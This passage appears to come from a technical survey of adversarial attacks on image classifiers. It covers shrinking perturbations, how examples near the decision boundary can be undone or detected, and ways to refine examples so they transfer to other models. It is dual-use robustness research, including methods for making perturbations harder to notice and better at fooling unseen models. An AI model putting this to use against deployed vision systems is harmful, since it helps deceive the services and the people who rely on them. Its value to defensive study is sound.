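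*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) describes a phase that is independent of the attack. It takes the output of any attack and chooses an integer brightness level for each pixel value, keeping the image adversarial. It aims to make the changes as hard to detect as possible rather than to minimise L0 or L2.

The weaker claim is reasonable because most attacks include perturbation size in their objective, and several earlier reduction stages are part of a particular attack. Nguyen and colleagues' more distinctive contribution is the autoencoder that predicts which changes are redundant.

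Newer attacks still include reduction stages. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacks networks that communicate through brief pulses. The attack selects the pixels with the largest gradients, then removes changes one by one, starting with the pixel that has the least influence on the loss. It stops at the first removal that would undo the attack. On the linear classifier above, this order correctly restores the second value and leaves the first changed. The greedy algorithm goes by position, so it would reach the same result after wasting one query on the first value.

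### Shrinking after a strong attack

An attacker who has gradients and wants a small L2 distance gains little from shrinking the examples a good minimum-norm attack produces. In tests by Karli and colleagues on Inception v3, I-FGSM examples had a larger L2 distance after shrinking (0.55) than Carlini–Wagner examples had without it (0.38), and shrinking the Carlini–Wagner examples did not reduce their distance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to shrinking because the method was limited to ten small steps.

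A perturbation can be longer than necessary even if shrinking it further would stop it from being adversarial. PGD-Imp, by Li and colleagues, stops just past the boundary, and they report that this makes the result insensitive to the budget and the number of steps. But its perturbations can still be too long, like (−1.25, −1.25) in the linear example, which is exactly on the boundary but 12% longer than necessary.

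Shrinking is more useful when a strong attack exists but the attacker can't run it properly. The attacker might have a transferred example that fools an online service but no access to the service's gradients. Scaling that example takes about ten queries, whereas HopSkipJump needs thousands to find a good direction. The attacker may also have stopped an attack early to save time. Short Carlini–Wagner runs can leave perturbations more than three times as long as a full search does. Rony and colleagues measured this but didn't test how much of the excess scaling would remove, though trying it takes little computation.

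Another reason to shrink an example is to improve it on a measure that the attack didn't optimise. The LPIPS version of the method by Karli and colleagues improved even Carlini–Wagner examples, so an example near its minimum under one distance can still improve under another. But this isn't strong evidence that shrinking is necessary, because the LPIPS distances were already tiny and ALMA can minimise LPIPS during the attack. The practical advantage of shrinking is that it can apply a new measure to old examples without changing or rerunning the attack that made them.

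No paper discussed here compares a weak attack followed by shrinking with a strong attack using the same number of queries. The large percentage reductions that Nguyen and colleagues report don't show that a shrunk example can match one from DDN or FMN.

### Why examples near the boundary are easy to undo

A small perturbation that leaves an image on the decision boundary is fragile, because another small change can move the image back. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use this as a defence by attacking the adversarial example again, without knowing the original image or its label. The second attack lowers the model's confidence in the current, wrong label until the label changes, and they treat the new label as correct.

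On the linear classifier, the shortest adversarial perturbation is (−1.5, −0.5). Moving from there in the direction (3, 1) raises the score and leads straight back to the original. Real networks have curved boundaries and many classes, so the second attack can also end at a new wrong label.

Morimoto and colleagues tested 1,000 examples for each combination of attack and dataset, using digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tried FGSM, repeated FGSM and DeepFool as the second attack.

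| First attack | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.2–100% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.1–100% |
| FGSM | 91.9–99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 91.1–98.9% |

Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump produce examples near the decision boundary, whereas LocalSearch, which uses only the model's scores, tends to produce examples farther away. The defence also recovered the original labels of most LocalSearch examples, so distance from the boundary gives an attack only limited protection against it.

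The defence also needs a separate detector, because it assumes that every input is adversarial and would change the label of an ordinary photograph. Some detectors rely on the same weakness. "Attack as defence" counts how many steps a second attack needs to change the label, and Attackdist measures how large the second perturbation is. Small values suggest that someone has already moved the image close to a boundary. Shrinking can therefore help these detectors find an example while making it harder for a person to notice.

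### Why they transfer poorly

Different models have slightly different boundaries. Suppose a second classifier also gives the original a score of 5 but is 10% less sensitive to the first value, so its gradient is (2.7, 1). The full perturbation, (−2, −2), lowers its score to −2.4 and changes its prediction. The three perturbations that end on the first classifier's boundary, including the shortest one, all fail on the second, leaving scores between 0.38 and 0.50.

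In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) partly attribute the poor transfer of minimum-norm attacks to this difference between boundaries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AdvAD transfers less well than attacks that use larger perturbations and are designed for transfer.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), Huang, Katsman and colleagues measured how much transferability can be lost. They attacked each of four CIFAR-10 networks with Carlini–Wagner and tested the examples on the other three. The attacked networks' accuracy fell to between 2% and 7%, but the others kept 84% to 92%, compared with about 95% on unaltered images. Carlini–Wagner examples lie just past the attacked model's boundary, and shrinking an example from a stronger attack would move it towards the same position.

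### Refining an example for transfer

The Intermediate Level Attack, or ILA, that Huang and colleagues propose also takes a finished adversarial example, but makes it transfer better instead of making it smaller. It works with the features that the attacker's own network computes at one of its middle layers. Let Δ′ be the change that the finished example causes in these features, and Δ″ the change caused by the new image. ILA maximises the dot product

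Δ′ · Δ″

This rewards a larger change in the features as long as it points in roughly the same direction as before. If Δ′ is (2, 1), a new change of (3, 1) scores 7, compared with 5 for Δ′ itself. A change of (0, 4) is larger than either but scores only 4 because it points in a different direction.

ILA starts again from the original image and uses the existing adversarial example only as a guide, although Huang and colleagues call this fine-tuning. It takes small steps according to the sign of the gradient and keeps every change within an L∞ budget. The result can therefore contain changes that the existing example didn't have.

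In ILA, later layers of the attacker's network more accurately indicate which direction transfers best, but the last few respond almost linearly, which makes them too specific to that network. Without needing access to the target, Huang and colleagues measure how many times more ILA disturbs the features than the original attack did at each layer, and pick the latest layer where this ratio has a peak.

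The table shows each network's accuracy on examples made for ResNet18, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Network tested | Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner with ILA | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 itself | 7.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| SENet18 | 85.4% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 84.4% | 41.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.6% | 57.3% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

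The large gains for Carlini–Wagner probably come partly from longer perturbations. Huang and colleagues used steps of 0.002 for the MI-FGSM tests, and ten steps of that size could change a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 1.1, several times the usual Carlini–Wagner distance. MI-FGSM is a better test of the direction alone because it already works within an L∞ budget. ILA lowered the other networks' accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points when applied to MI-FGSM examples from each of the four source networks. It also made MI-FGSM less effective on ResNet18 when that was the source network, so refining an example for other models can weaken it against the model it was made for.

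### Keeping a margin for other models

Liu and colleagues try to keep the perturbation small without losing transfer. They divide the attacker's own models into one group for making the example and another for checking it. The attack starts with a small budget and gradually increases it, continuing from the previous solution each time. It stops when the probability the checking models assign to the correct class falls below a set threshold, which provides a margin. Each image therefore gets its own budget.

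At the settings that gave each its best overall score, this method succeeded more often against an unseen network than a fixed-budget attack did (69.4% versus 63.9%). It also scored higher on a measure that rewards small perturbations (0.136 versus 0.115). The method won a 2021 competition with 1,559 teams, in which human referees rated image quality. Its average quality rating was 24% above the nearest rival's, although its lead in the final score was only 4.6%.

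An attacker could use the same check to decide when to stop shrinking a finished example. The attacker could stop while a second model was still wrong by a set margin, rather than continue to the decision boundary of the model used to make the example. The perturbation would be larger than the minimum needed to fool either model, but more likely to fool a third.
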